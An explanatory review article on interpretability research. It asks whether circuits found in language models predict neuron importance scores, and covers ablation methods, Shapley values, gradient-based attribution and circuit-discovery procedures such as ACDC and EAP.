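# Can circuits predict which neurons matter? Circuit analysis and neuron importance scores compared

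## What it means for a neuron to matter, and what a circuit is

A language model given the words "The parents" should continue with "are", not "is". Linguists call this subject-verb number agreement. The model has to detect that the subject is plural and carry that information to where it produces the verb. Only some of its many thousands of internal units, called neurons, take part. Researchers look for them in two ways. They can score every neuron by how much the output depends on it, or they can work out a circuit, an account of how a small group of parts produces the output together. Whether the circuit can predict the scores is an open question. It is also ambiguous, because "neuron", "matter" and "predict" each have more than one meaning in the literature.

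### Neurons, metrics and ablations

Most current language models are transformers: stacks of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. The MLP works on each position separately. Both add their results to a running sum, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. If h is the residual stream at one position, a standard MLP computes

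a = σ(W₁h + b₁), and then output = W₂a + b₂

where W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ hold learned weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. A neuron is one entry of a, and its activation is the value of that entry on a given input. (In an image network the counterpart is one convolutional filter.) Each activation multiplies its own column of W₂, so a neuron pushes the residual stream along one fixed direction and the activation sets how far. Pythia-1b, a small open model that comes up repeatedly below, has 16 layers of 8,192 neurons, about 131,000 in all.

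A single neuron can contribute noticeably to a model's behavior. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found that neuron 2069 in layer 13 of a Gemma model contributes more to subject-verb agreement than any other neuron in its MLP. The neuron's activation is negative after a singular subject and positive after a plural one, and in each case it promotes the matching verb form.

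Some authors use "neuron" more loosely, which changes the results. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied the word to any coordinate of the model's internal vectors, and needed around 1,500 neurons to account for half of the agreement performance of the tiny model Pythia-70M. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two usages in Llama 3.1 8B and found that circuits made of entries of a were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries of the MLP's output. They attribute this to σ acting on each entry of a separately, which gives each entry some identity of its own, while nothing singles out the coordinates of the output.

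A neuron is important only relative to a set of prompts and a metric, the number used to measure the neuron's effect. A language model assigns every candidate next word a score, called its logit. For agreement, Arora and colleagues used the logit difference, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after "The parents". Accuracy is another possible metric, but the two can change in opposite directions. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed agreement through the training of pythia-1b. Accuracy fell from 99.0% early on to 94.8% at the end, while the average logit difference between the right and wrong verb rose from 3.21 to 3.48. A neuron that acts only on sentences the model already gets right can increase the logit difference without improving accuracy.

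An ablation replaces a neuron's activation with some other value and lets the rest of the network run as usual. A neuron's single-ablation effect is the fall in the metric when only that neuron is ablated. Zero is the simplest replacement value, but it may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Using the neuron's mean activation over a dataset removes only the information specific to the current input. A third option is to use the neuron's activation on a contrasting input. Marks and colleagues describe this with "The teacher" and "The teachers". They run the model on the singular input, give one neuron the activation it has on the plural input, and measure how far the model's preference moves from "is" towards "are". Mean ablation tests whether the model can do without the neuron's information, while the swap tests whether the neuron can pass on the wrong information,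 so a neuron may score high on one test and low on the other.

### Circuits, faithfulness and completeness

A forward pass of a network is a graph of computations, each feeding later ones. A circuit is a small subgraph claimed to produce a given behaviour. Its nodes are neurons, attention heads or whole blocks, and its edges represent the flow of information between them. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two nodes, since it may do different things at each.

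Yao and colleagues give an unusually compact example, a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head that handles subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b, in sentences that begin like "The key to the cabinet". Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns. The attention head, in layer 13, moves the number information to the position where the model predicts the verb. Eight neurons in the last two layers then influence the choice of verb form. Some promote the correct form, and others apparently work against it.

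Two ratios grade such a claim. Write m(M) for the metric of the intact model M, m(∅) for its value when every candidate node is ablated, m(C) for its value when everything outside the circuit C is ablated, and m(M∖C) for its value when the circuit itself is ablated. Then

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that the circuit preserves on its own, and a perfect circuit scores 1. Completeness is the share that remains without the circuit, and a perfect circuit scores 0. Both ratios can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, faithfulness exceeds 1 when a circuit outperforms the full model, which can happen if the ablation removes parts that made the right answer less likely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "completeness" differently, for the share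 of the behaviour that a circuit accounts for, so a high score is good.

Both ratios are needed to judge a circuit. If a model has two parallel routes to the right verb, a circuit containing only one of them could be faithful, because one route suffices, but badly incomplete, because the other still works when the first is removed. The scores also depend on the baseline, as Yao and colleagues' figures show. The intact model's gap on their test sentences is 3.48, and mean-ablating the 18 neurons and the head reduces it to 0.76, which is 22% of its original size. But ablating everything in the layers and positions they set out to explain still leaves a gap of 0.58. Measured against that baseline, only about 6% of the behaviour survives the loss of the circuit. They say that this circuit is not the model's whole agreement mechanism, and they point to a second attention head and to neurons at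 the preposition that also carry the signal.

A circuit can be highly faithful without being a single mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) extracted one circuit from an equal mix of addition problems and a task of recalling which object is in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, this circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. But a circuit extracted from addition alone scored −0.17 on the box task, and one extracted from the box task alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was mostly the two separate circuits combined.

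The larger limitation for neuron importance is that both ratios measure the set of neurons as a whole, not each neuron's contribution. In a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.9, three neurons might account for nearly all of that score, or two hundred might contribute equally.

### From vision filters to language-model circuits

Barez and colleagues trace the modern search for meaningful units to image networks. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, and found edge detectors in the first layers and more complex patterns in later ones. In 2020, Olah and colleagues turned such observations into a research programme called "Circuits". They proposed that networks consist of interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms.

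In 2019 Lakretz and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word. They identified two neurons that carry grammatical number and described them as serving long-distance agreement. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020) followed the paths from subject to verb instead, and found that the same two neurons were also the only important ones when the subject and verb are adjacent. Path analysis and neuron-by-neuron analysis had therefore led to different accounts of what particular neurons do before anyone had published a transformer circuit. For transformers, Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, measured the causal effect of neurons on agreement. They found that sentences with similar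 structure relied on similar sets of neurons, and that there were two distinct mechanisms depending on the syntax.

The best-known language-model circuit contains no neurons. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues used 26 attention heads in seven classes to explain how GPT-2 small works out who receives the object in a sentence about two people. Many researchers avoided using neurons as nodes because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Marks and colleagues instead used features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions, ideally each representing one concept. Arora and colleagues later returned to neurons and achieved close to perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement with about 200 of them, using 300 training pairs per task and testing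 on 40 held-out pairs. Circuits made of neurons can be compared directly with neuron importance scores, whereas a circuit of heads or features must first be translated into neurons.

### Membership, importance and meaning

Three statements about a neuron are easy to confuse: that it belongs to a circuit, that it has a large importance score, and that it matches a human concept such as "plural noun". In the best cases all three hold. For example, the ten subject neurons in pythia-1b look like plural detectors, came largely from a ranking by attribution score, and are in the circuit.

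A neuron can have one of these properties without the others. In pythia-1b, the neurons at the preposition carry agreement signal, but Yao and colleagues left them out of the circuit because they wanted a sparse account of one route. The neurons that seem to oppose the correct verb are in the circuit even though their scores are negative, because removing them would be expected to raise the metric. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress the difference between information that a network represents and information that it uses. Networks encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require, so a neuron could respond to every plural even if nothing downstream depended on it. Hu and colleagues also distinguish showing that a component has an effect from showing what its role is. An importance score measures at most the effect,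 while a circuit is supposed to explain the role as well.

During pythia-1b's training, many neurons stayed important while the connections around them changed. Partway through, the smallest set of top-ranked subject neurons that carried at least half of the agreement effect had 21 members, and 18 of them were still in the corresponding set at the end. Over the whole of training, however, the main route moved from a head in layer 15 to the one in layer 13, and the neurons shifted with it.

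### Two senses of "predict"

In the weak sense, a circuit predicts importance if two rankings of the same neurons, computed on the same prompts, correlate. Barez and colleagues recommend a check of this kind, correlating the scores a method assigns with the measured effects of intervening. The check is worth doing, but the correlation can be high even when the circuit's edges contribute nothing. Arora and colleagues, for example, build their circuits from the neurons with the highest attribution scores. If one importance score determines which neurons are in the circuit, agreement with another importance score mostly shows that the two scores are alike.

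Prediction in the strong sense means fixing the circuit in advance, deriving from it which neurons should matter, and then measuring importance on new prompts or for a new metric. This test is much harder to pass by accident.

The nearest evidence so far concerns whole circuits, and it is mixed. Yao and colleagues found their circuit on sentences with a prepositional phrase, then tested it on other sentence types. Mean-ablating it removed 78% of the agreement gap on the original type, 86% and 76% on two kinds of relative clause, 67% on sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and 73% on natural sentences from Wikipedia. The circuit failed on templates with an added adverb. Rai and colleagues tested transfer between 136 pairs of variants of the same task in three models, and counted a failure only when the loss of faithfulness exceeded sampling noise. Circuits transferred in both directions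 in 43 pairs, in one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. In one model, the faithfulness of a circuit for recalling the first item of a list fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when the task was to recall the eighth.

Rai and colleagues studied edges between heads and MLP blocks, so their result doesn't directly apply to neurons. Still, a circuit that no longer reproduces the behaviour on new prompts is unlikely to rank its neurons correctly on those prompts. Agreement is probably one of the easier tests.

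Engineers who prune a network, edit out a fault or monitor a few neurons for a warning sign need the strong sense, because they have to choose those neurons before seeing the inputs that will matter. Some results are encouraging. Marks and colleagues took a profession classifier that had learned to rely on gender, deleted the features that a human judged irrelevant, and raised its accuracy on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5%. Arora and colleagues rescaled one neuron and, in a majority of their examples, changed the model's top answer from a state's capital to the state itself. But Barez and colleagues caution that even a causally validated mechanism doesn't guarantee reliable control, partly because other components can compensate for the changed one.

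Predicting which neurons matter also tests the circuit itself. If ten neurons carry the information about whether a subject is singular or plural, removing them should hurt subject-verb agreement where the circuit implies it will, and by as much. If it doesn't, either the explanation is wrong or the rest of the network has compensated, and the effect of a single ablation isn't enough to distinguish them.

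## How a neuron's importance is measured

Ablating one neuron shows what it adds while every other neuron is working. Its effect may differ when some of the others are ablated, so the most thorough importance scores average the effect over many partly ablated versions of the network. This takes many runs, and most work on language models instead uses faster scores that estimate the effect from gradients. All of these scores depend on the value that replaces an ablated activation.

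### The ablation game

Let N be the set of n neurons under study. For any subset S of N, v(S) is the value of the metric when the neurons in S are intact and the rest are ablated. An intact neuron still computes its activation from its inputs, so its activation can change when upstream neurons are ablated. This setup comes from game theory, with neurons as players and v(S) as the payoff to the coalition S.

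The measures introduced so far are all readings of this one function. A neuron's single-ablation effect is v(N) − v(N∖{i}). If the candidate nodes of a circuit C are neurons, its faithfulness depends on v(C) and its completeness on v(N∖C). The Shapley value uses every subset:

φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / (n−1 choose |S|), summed over all S that leave out i

The term in square brackets is neuron i's marginal contribution, the change in the metric when i joins S. Dividing by the binomial coefficient averages these contributions over all subsets of the same size, and the factor 1/n averages over the n possible sizes. The result equals the average change in the metric when i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the neurons one at a time.

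Suppose there are only two neurons, A and B, and the logit difference is 0 with neither, 1 with A alone, 0 with B alone and 3 with both. A adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. B adds 0 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1. The two values add up to 3, the logit difference with both neurons. The single-ablation effects are 3 for A and 2 for B, which add up to 5 because the part of the logit difference that needs both neurons is counted twice.

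Four properties single out the Shapley value:

- The values of all neurons add up to v(N) − v(∅), the whole difference that the neurons make.
- A neuron that never changes the metric, whichever others are intact, has the value zero.
- Two neurons that are interchangeable in every subset have equal values.
- If a metric is the sum of two others, a neuron's value is the sum of its values for those two.

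Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other formula has all four. The proof, which Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, restate for neurons, also shows how the formula treats neurons that work together. Take a metric that is 1 when every neuron in some group R is intact and 0 otherwise. Neurons outside R never matter and get zero. Those inside are interchangeable, so each gets 1/|R|. Up to a constant, any v is a weighted sum of such all-or-nothing metrics, with weights

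c(R) = Σ (−1)^(|R|−|T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of R

and therefore φᵢ is the sum of c(R)/|R| over all groups R that contain i. For a pair, c(R) is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that the two separate effects don't add up to. In the example it is 2, and each neuron receives half.

This equal split follows from the axioms and isn't a discovery about the network. The axioms describe a fair division of a payoff, which is reasonable for dividing credit for a behaviour. Someone who wants to delete one neuron and keep the rest needs the single-ablation effect instead.

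### Estimating the value by sampling

An exact calculation needs the metric for every subset. That is about a million measurements for 20 neurons and hopeless for the 131,000 of pythia-1b. The usual estimator samples orders instead:

1. Put the neurons in a random order.
2. Measure the metric of the intact network.
3. Ablate the neurons one after another in that order, without restoring any, and measure the metric after each step.
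4. Credit each neuron with the fall in the metric at its own step.
5. Repeat with new random orders and average each neuron's credits.

One sweep gives one sample of each neuron's credit. The credits within a sweep add up to v(N) − v(∅), and each neuron's average credit across sweeps converges to its Shapley value. Convergence is slow, since halving the error takes about four times as many sweeps.

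Keinan and colleagues brought this approach to neural networks in 2004 and called it multi-perturbation Shapley analysis. Later work used Shapley values to prune fairly small models. Ghorbani and Zou then scaled the method to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, trained on ImageNet photographs. They ablated a filter by fixing its output at its mean over a set of images, and didn't retrain the network afterwards.

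Truncation is one of two shortcuts that make sampling practical. After about a tenth of its filters are removed at random, Inception-v3 hardly works, and removing more changes almost nothing. The algorithm therefore ends a sweep once accuracy falls below a threshold (20% in one appendix, 10% in another) and records zero for the remaining filters. This skips more than 90% of the runs in a sweep.

Truncation also shows that nearly all of a filter's Shapley value comes from networks with at least nine tenths of their filters intact. A circuit is a small, carefully chosen subset that works on its own, and random orders would almost never produce one. So in a network like this, faithfulness and Shapley values depend on very different parts of the same function v.

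The other shortcut is a bandit algorithm, which concentrates sampling where it is most informative. Ghorbani and Zou wanted to find only the 100 most important filters. They kept a confidence interval for each filter and stopped sampling a filter once its interval lay clearly above or below the hundredth-largest value. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, this took 8.7% of the samples the plain estimator needed, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.988. Scoring Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines.

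### The top filters change with the metric

Measured by overall accuracy, importance in Inception-v3 was concentrated in a few filters. Ablating the ten filters with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%. Ablating the top twenty reduced it to 8%, and ablating the top thirty reduced it to chance. Ablating twenty random filters did not change accuracy.

Thirty filters are less than 0.2% of the network, so the highest-ranked filters clearly matter, but it is less clear why. The top hundred filters lie mostly in the early layers, and the important early filters respond to features such as dark areas or vertical stripes. Almost every later computation could depend on such filters. A high value for overall accuracy may therefore show that a filter is broadly useful without tying it to any particular behaviour.

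To measure importance for more specific behaviours, Ghorbani and Zou changed the metric to recall on a single class, such as "zebra" or "carousel". Recall is the share of images of that class that the network labels correctly. Ablating the top 40 filters for a class badly damaged recognition of that class but left overall accuracy intact. These filters tended to be in deeper layers. Overall accuracy held up partly because Ghorbani and Zou had already excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to it. They also had only 25 images per class for scoring and 25 for testing.

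For the four classes shown in the class experiments, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values lowered recall more effectively than removing those with the largest single-ablation effects. Ranking filters by the size of their weights or responses also worked less well than ranking them by Shapley value.

In a SqueezeNet trained to classify gender, each filter's importance was measured by its effect on accuracy on a set of faces balanced by gender and race. A negative value meant that the filter lowered accuracy. Ablating the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on the faces of black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%.

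Adversarial attacks add imperceptible changes to an image to force a chosen wrong label. For these attacks, the metric was the attack's success rate minus accuracy on clean images. Ablating the top 16 filters cut the success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 74% to 67%. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters were removed can design a new attack.

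The rank correlation between these adversarial values and the values for ordinary accuracy was only 0.3. Shapley values add across metrics, so each adversarial value is the filter's value for attack success minus its value for accuracy. This subtraction lowers the correlation, so the filters that attacks exploit probably overlap more with the filters that matter for accuracy than 0.3 suggests. Even so, we can't expect a circuit traced for one metric to predict importance for another.

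### Neurons, experts and generated faces

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied multi-perturbation Shapley analysis to a different kind of unit in each of three kinds of network.

In small multilayer perceptrons that classify handwritten digits, ablating a hidden neuron meant setting its activation to zero. In networks with 200 hidden neurons, ablating the 40 most important ones reduced accuracy to chance if training had penalised large weights, but only to about 50% if it hadn't. The penalty had made the networks rely mainly on a few neurons, each used for several digits. Classifying digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9, also depended on similar neurons.

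Dixit and colleagues then compared each neuron's Shapley value with the average size of its incoming and outgoing weights. The correlation was close to zero in networks of up to 50 neurons trained without a penalty on the weights, but high at every network size when training penalized the weights' absolute size. Average weight size is a crude structural predictor because it doesn't account for where the weights lead, so a circuit should do better. But the result shows that a structural predictor can work in one network and fail in another that does the same task.

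The units scored in Mixtral-8x7B, a large language model, were much bigger. Each of its 32 layers contains eight MLP blocks, called experts, and a routing network picks two for each token (a word or part of a word). Dixit and colleagues scored all 256 experts from 1,000 random orders, on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. The early layers mattered for all three tasks. Arithmetic also relied heavily on the middle layers, which contributed very little to recalling capitals.

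They also tested whether the scores carried over to a harder task. They ranked experts by their value on plain arithmetic, then removed them while the model solved school maths word problems. Accuracy began at about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered it by 14%, removing a single top-ranked expert lowered it by about as much, and removing the top 40 brought it to zero. This is prediction in the strong sense, but it uses importance scores from one task to predict effects on another and involves no circuit.

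The last network generates pictures of faces. Dixit and colleagues treated each of its 1,987 filters as a unit, ablated filters by setting them to zero, and calculated a separate Shapley value for each filter at every pixel of the output. Early filters contributed to large facial features, and late ones to edges and textures. When the researchers ablated a cluster of filters that contributed to teeth, the network generated a convincing smile with closed lips. When they ablated the clusters for eyes and teeth together, a dark shape appeared around the eyes. A filter's contribution to the intact picture was therefore a poor predictor of how the picture would change when the filter was removed.

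Dixit and colleagues say that the method shows what a unit contributes but not how it does so. Neither they nor Ghorbani and Zou scored individual neurons in a language model.

### Estimates from gradients

Measuring single-ablation effects takes one run for each neuron, and Shapley sampling in a large model costs far more. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with one approximation. Write x for the original prompt, such as "The parents", and x′ for a contrasting one, such as "The parent". The score of neuron i is

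[aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′)] · ∂m/∂aᵢ

where aᵢ is the neuron's activation and ∂m/∂aᵢ is the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes for a tiny change in that activation. A single backward pass, the computation that networks also use in training, gives the gradient for every neuron at once.

The approximation assumes that the gradient is constant between the two activations. Suppose the metric is max(0, a − 1), and the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. The true difference in the metric is 2, but the score is 3 if the gradient is taken at 3, where it is 1, and 0 if it is taken at 0, where it is 0. The score therefore depends on which prompt is used for the gradient, and papers differ on this. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the contrasting prompt, so its scores estimate how much the metric recovers when one neuron's original activation is restored.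 Arora and colleagues use the original prompt in their version of relevance patching, described below, so their scores estimate how much the metric falls when one neuron loses its original activation.

Integrated gradients deals with the changing rate by averaging the gradient over the steps in between. Arora and colleagues write the score as

[aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′)] · ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂aᵢ dα, with aᵢ set to aᵢ(x′) + α·[aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′)]

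In the example above, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so the score is 3 × ⅔ = 2. This is correct because the formula changes only neuron i's activation, and integrating the metric's rate of change along that path gives the total change in the metric. The exact score is therefore the neuron's single-ablation effect, with its activation on x′ as the replacement value.

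Integrated gradients would be an odd way to compute the effect of ablating a single neuron, because ablating it directly takes one run and no gradients. Arora and colleagues report using ten backward passes, which is too few to move hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time, so their code presumably moves many together, perhaps a whole layer. This changes the scores when neurons interact. For example, if the metric is a₁·a₂ and both activations go from 0 to 1, moving each neuron alone while the other stays at 1 gives both a score of 1. Moving them together gives each ½, which is also the Shapley value. If a whole layer moves together, its scores add up to the effect of ablating the entire layer, and the effect of each interaction is divided among the neurons involved. Depending on the implementation, an integrated-gradients score can therefore be a single-ablation effect or something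 closer to a Shapley value within one layer. Ghorbani and Zou object to methods that treat one layer's neurons as inputs, because the scores leave out interactions with neurons in other layers.

Other variants have similar names. Neuron conductance moves the network's input from x′ to x and adds up the part of the output change that flows through each neuron. Arora and colleagues call it arguably the most principled version. Ghorbani and Zou compared it with Shapley values in Inception-v3 and found that they had to remove twice as many filters to do the same damage when they chose the filters by conductance. Another variant also moves the input, but it averages the gradient first and then multiplies by the total change in the neuron's activation. It approximates conductance well only if the activation changes at a fairly steady rate.

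### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) returns to a single backward pass, but in that pass it holds three nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values for the current prompt: the factor that rescales the residual stream before each block, the attention weights that determine how much each head takes from each position, and part of the MLP's nonlinearity. The forward pass, and so the model's output, stays the same.

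Llama's MLPs use a function called SiLU, which turns an input z into z · s(z), where s(z) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. RelP freezes s(z) and treats the output as proportional to z. At z = −2, the true slope of SiLU is about −0.09, which describes the effect of a tiny change in z. The frozen slope is 0.12, and multiplying it by −2 gives −0.24, exactly the function's output, so it accounts for the output as a whole.

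Each activation in Llama's MLPs is also a product, SiLU(g) · u, where g and u are separate linear functions of the residual stream. SiLU(g) is g · s(g), where s is the sigmoid. With s(g) frozen, doubling the stream doubles both g and u, which quadruples the activation. Input times gradient is then twice the output. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such multiplication, which is called the half rule. Without this rule, a path's score would double each time the path passed through an MLP.

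With both changes, the total score stays the same from layer to layer when activations are measured from zero. Arora and colleagues call this property "completeness", which is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit. The proof doesn't directly apply to scores that use a contrasting prompt, because the frozen values come from only one of the two prompts. Even with this property, RelP scores don't add up across the whole network as Shapley values do, because if a neuron in layer 5 acts through a neuron in layer 10, both receive credit for the same contribution.

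Because RelP freezes the attention weights, its scores omit any effect a neuron has by changing where a later head attends. The scores should be most trustworthy for behaviours in which neurons change the information later heads carry but not where those heads attend.

In *RelP* (2025), Jafari and colleagues compared the method with activation patching, which swaps activations and measures the result, on a task of identifying who receives an object. RelP matched the measured effects better than attribution patching did for MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. But when Arora and colleagues ran RelP on a benchmark of circuits made of heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1, it had the same average error, 0.08, as ordinary attribution patching with contrasting prompts. Neither comparison tested the scores of single neurons against measured ablations.

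### The choice of replacement value

Every v(S) depends on what the ablated neurons output. Ghorbani and Zou used means and Dixit and colleagues used zeros, so their values would differ even for the same network. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, say an ablation can do harm by deleting information the model needs and by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value suggests a different input or conflicts with everything else in the network.

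They illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs, two labels, and one component that carries all the information. If that information is removed, the classifier should give each label a probability of one half. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite, although the component is no more important than before.

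Li and Janson argue that importance should reflect deletion alone. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean output. No replacement that is independent of the current input can give a lower average loss. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, and drawing a value at random from other inputs gives the average loss over many constants, which can't be lower than the loss for the best one. If everything downstream were linear and the loss were squared error, the best constant would be the mean.

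Six replacement values were compared on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the same object-recipient task. The "counterfactual" value comes from the same sentence with different names, and the "counterfactual mean" is an average over such sentences. Damage is measured by KL divergence, which is how far the model's predicted probabilities move from the original ones.

| Replacement value | Average damage | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Optimal damage as a share of this damage (median) |
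|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Value from a random input | 0.0559 | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, spoofing in Li and Janson's sense accounted for about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation and two thirds of the damage from mean ablation. Zero and counterfactual ablation also produced rankings of components that agreed only moderately, in the same model and on the same task. Optimal and counterfactual ablation did similar damage for the median component, but their averages differed by a factor of eight, so counterfactual ablation must do far more damage for some components.

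These components are much larger than neurons. A head's output is a vector, while a neuron's activation at one position is a single number, so replacing it may be less likely to cause spoofing. Spoofing becomes a risk again when many neurons are ablated at once, as in most subsets of the Shapley calculation.

Li and Janson measure damage by comparing the ablated model's predictions with the original model's, not with the right answer, so no ablation can have a negative score. Their measure would therefore count the neurons in pythia-1b that seem to work against the correct verb as important in the same way as the neurons that promote it, whereas a logit difference distinguishes the two.

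One alternative is to train a network with dropout, which switches off random units during training, so that the network learns to treat zero as the absence of information. But Li and Janson point out that this changes the network under study, because dropout rewards having several units do the same work. In line with this, Ghorbani and Zou found that a SqueezeNet trained with dropout had Shapley values closer to zero and held up better when they removed its most valuable filters, though removing the top 30 still ruined its performance.

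Arora and colleagues provide some evidence that the baseline used to score neurons need not match the one used to test circuits. In one set of experiments, they scored neurons relative to zero and tested the resulting circuits with mean ablation. The circuits were small and effective, and remained so when they tested with zeros instead. But this result concerns which neurons are included in a circuit, and their ranking can change even if the circuit still works well.

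Optimal ablation can in principle be combined with Shapley values. But the best constant to replace one neuron's activation depends on which other neurons are ablated, and Li and Janson consider it intractable to find new constants for every candidate circuit. A Shapley estimate involves thousands of subsets or more, so the constants would have to be fixed in advance and would not be optimal for most subsets.

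## How a circuit is turned into a prediction for each neuron

A circuit is a graph and an importance score is a number, so comparing the two requires a rule for turning the circuit into a number for each neuron. The simplest rule assigns 1 to neurons in the circuit and 0 to all others. Other rules add up the scores on a neuron's edges, trace its influence along every path to the output, or predict its effect from its weights or from the role an analyst assigns to it. Different rules can rank the neurons in the same circuit differently, so a failed prediction may be due to the rule rather than the circuit.

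### Membership

What membership means depends on how researchers found the circuit. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a procedure called ACDC, which decides about each edge by intervening on it:

1. Start with the model's whole graph and a set of prompts, each paired with a corrupted prompt that doesn't call for the behaviour.
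2. Work backwards from the output. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time and replace what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much this raises the KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and those of the graph as pruned so far.
4. If the rise is below a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.

The edges that remain form the circuit. In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

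ACDC resembles a single sweep of Shapley sampling, because each step measures what an edge adds while some other edges are already missing. But ACDC uses one fixed order, restores the edges that matter, and discards each measured effect after comparing it with τ. Suppose two neurons do the same job and either is enough. ACDC removes the one it reaches first, because removing it changes nothing, and then has to keep the other. The first neuron therefore scores 0 and the second scores 1, although their Shapley values are equal. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order affected their results.

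ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. If the metric is the logit difference, removing such a component improves the metric, so ACDC removes it. On the task of identifying who receives an object, runs that used the logit difference recovered none of the known negative heads, and runs that used KL divergence recovered them only at very small thresholds. ACDC could similarly miss the neurons in pythia-1b that seem to oppose the correct verb. The results also depend on the replacement value. On two toy transformers compiled from known programs, Conmy and colleagues recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros but got poor results with values from corrupted prompts.

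ACDC needs a run for every edge, and pythia-1b has about 8 billion pairs of neurons in different layers. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead applies attribution patching to edges and scores all of them with one backward pass. For an edge from u to v, the score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂xᵥ

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the original and corrupted prompts, xᵥ is v's input, and L is a loss, such as the metric with its sign reversed.

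Like attribution patching, EAP relies on the gradient at a single prompt. KL divergence from the intact model, for example, is at its minimum on the original prompt, so its gradient there is zero and every edge scores zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients, computed over several blends of the two prompts:

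(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) · Σ ∂L/∂xᵥ, summed over k = 1, …, m, with the gradient taken at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)

Here z and z′ are the two prompts' numerical encodings, which enter the first layer. Five steps were enough in practice. The simplest way to get a circuit is to keep the n edges with the largest absolute scores. Hanna and colleagues instead used a greedy search because it produced more faithful circuits, and then deleted nodes left without an input or an output. They selected edges by absolute score to keep components with a strong negative effect.

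Both procedures usually run on graphs of attention heads and MLP blocks. A 1 for an MLP block in pythia-1b doesn't show which of its 8,192 neurons matter. Arora and colleagues avoid this problem by selecting neurons directly.

Even when the circuit's nodes are neurons, reducing a graded score to yes or no discards much of its information. If the 18 circuit neurons in pythia-1b were exactly the 18 most important of its 131,000, the rank correlation between membership and importance would still be only about 0.02, because all the other neurons tie at zero for membership. In general, if a share p of the neurons is in the circuit and the selection is perfect, the correlation is √(3p(1−p)), which never exceeds 0.87. A more informative measure is how often a neuron inside the circuit outranks one outside it in importance, which in this example would be always.

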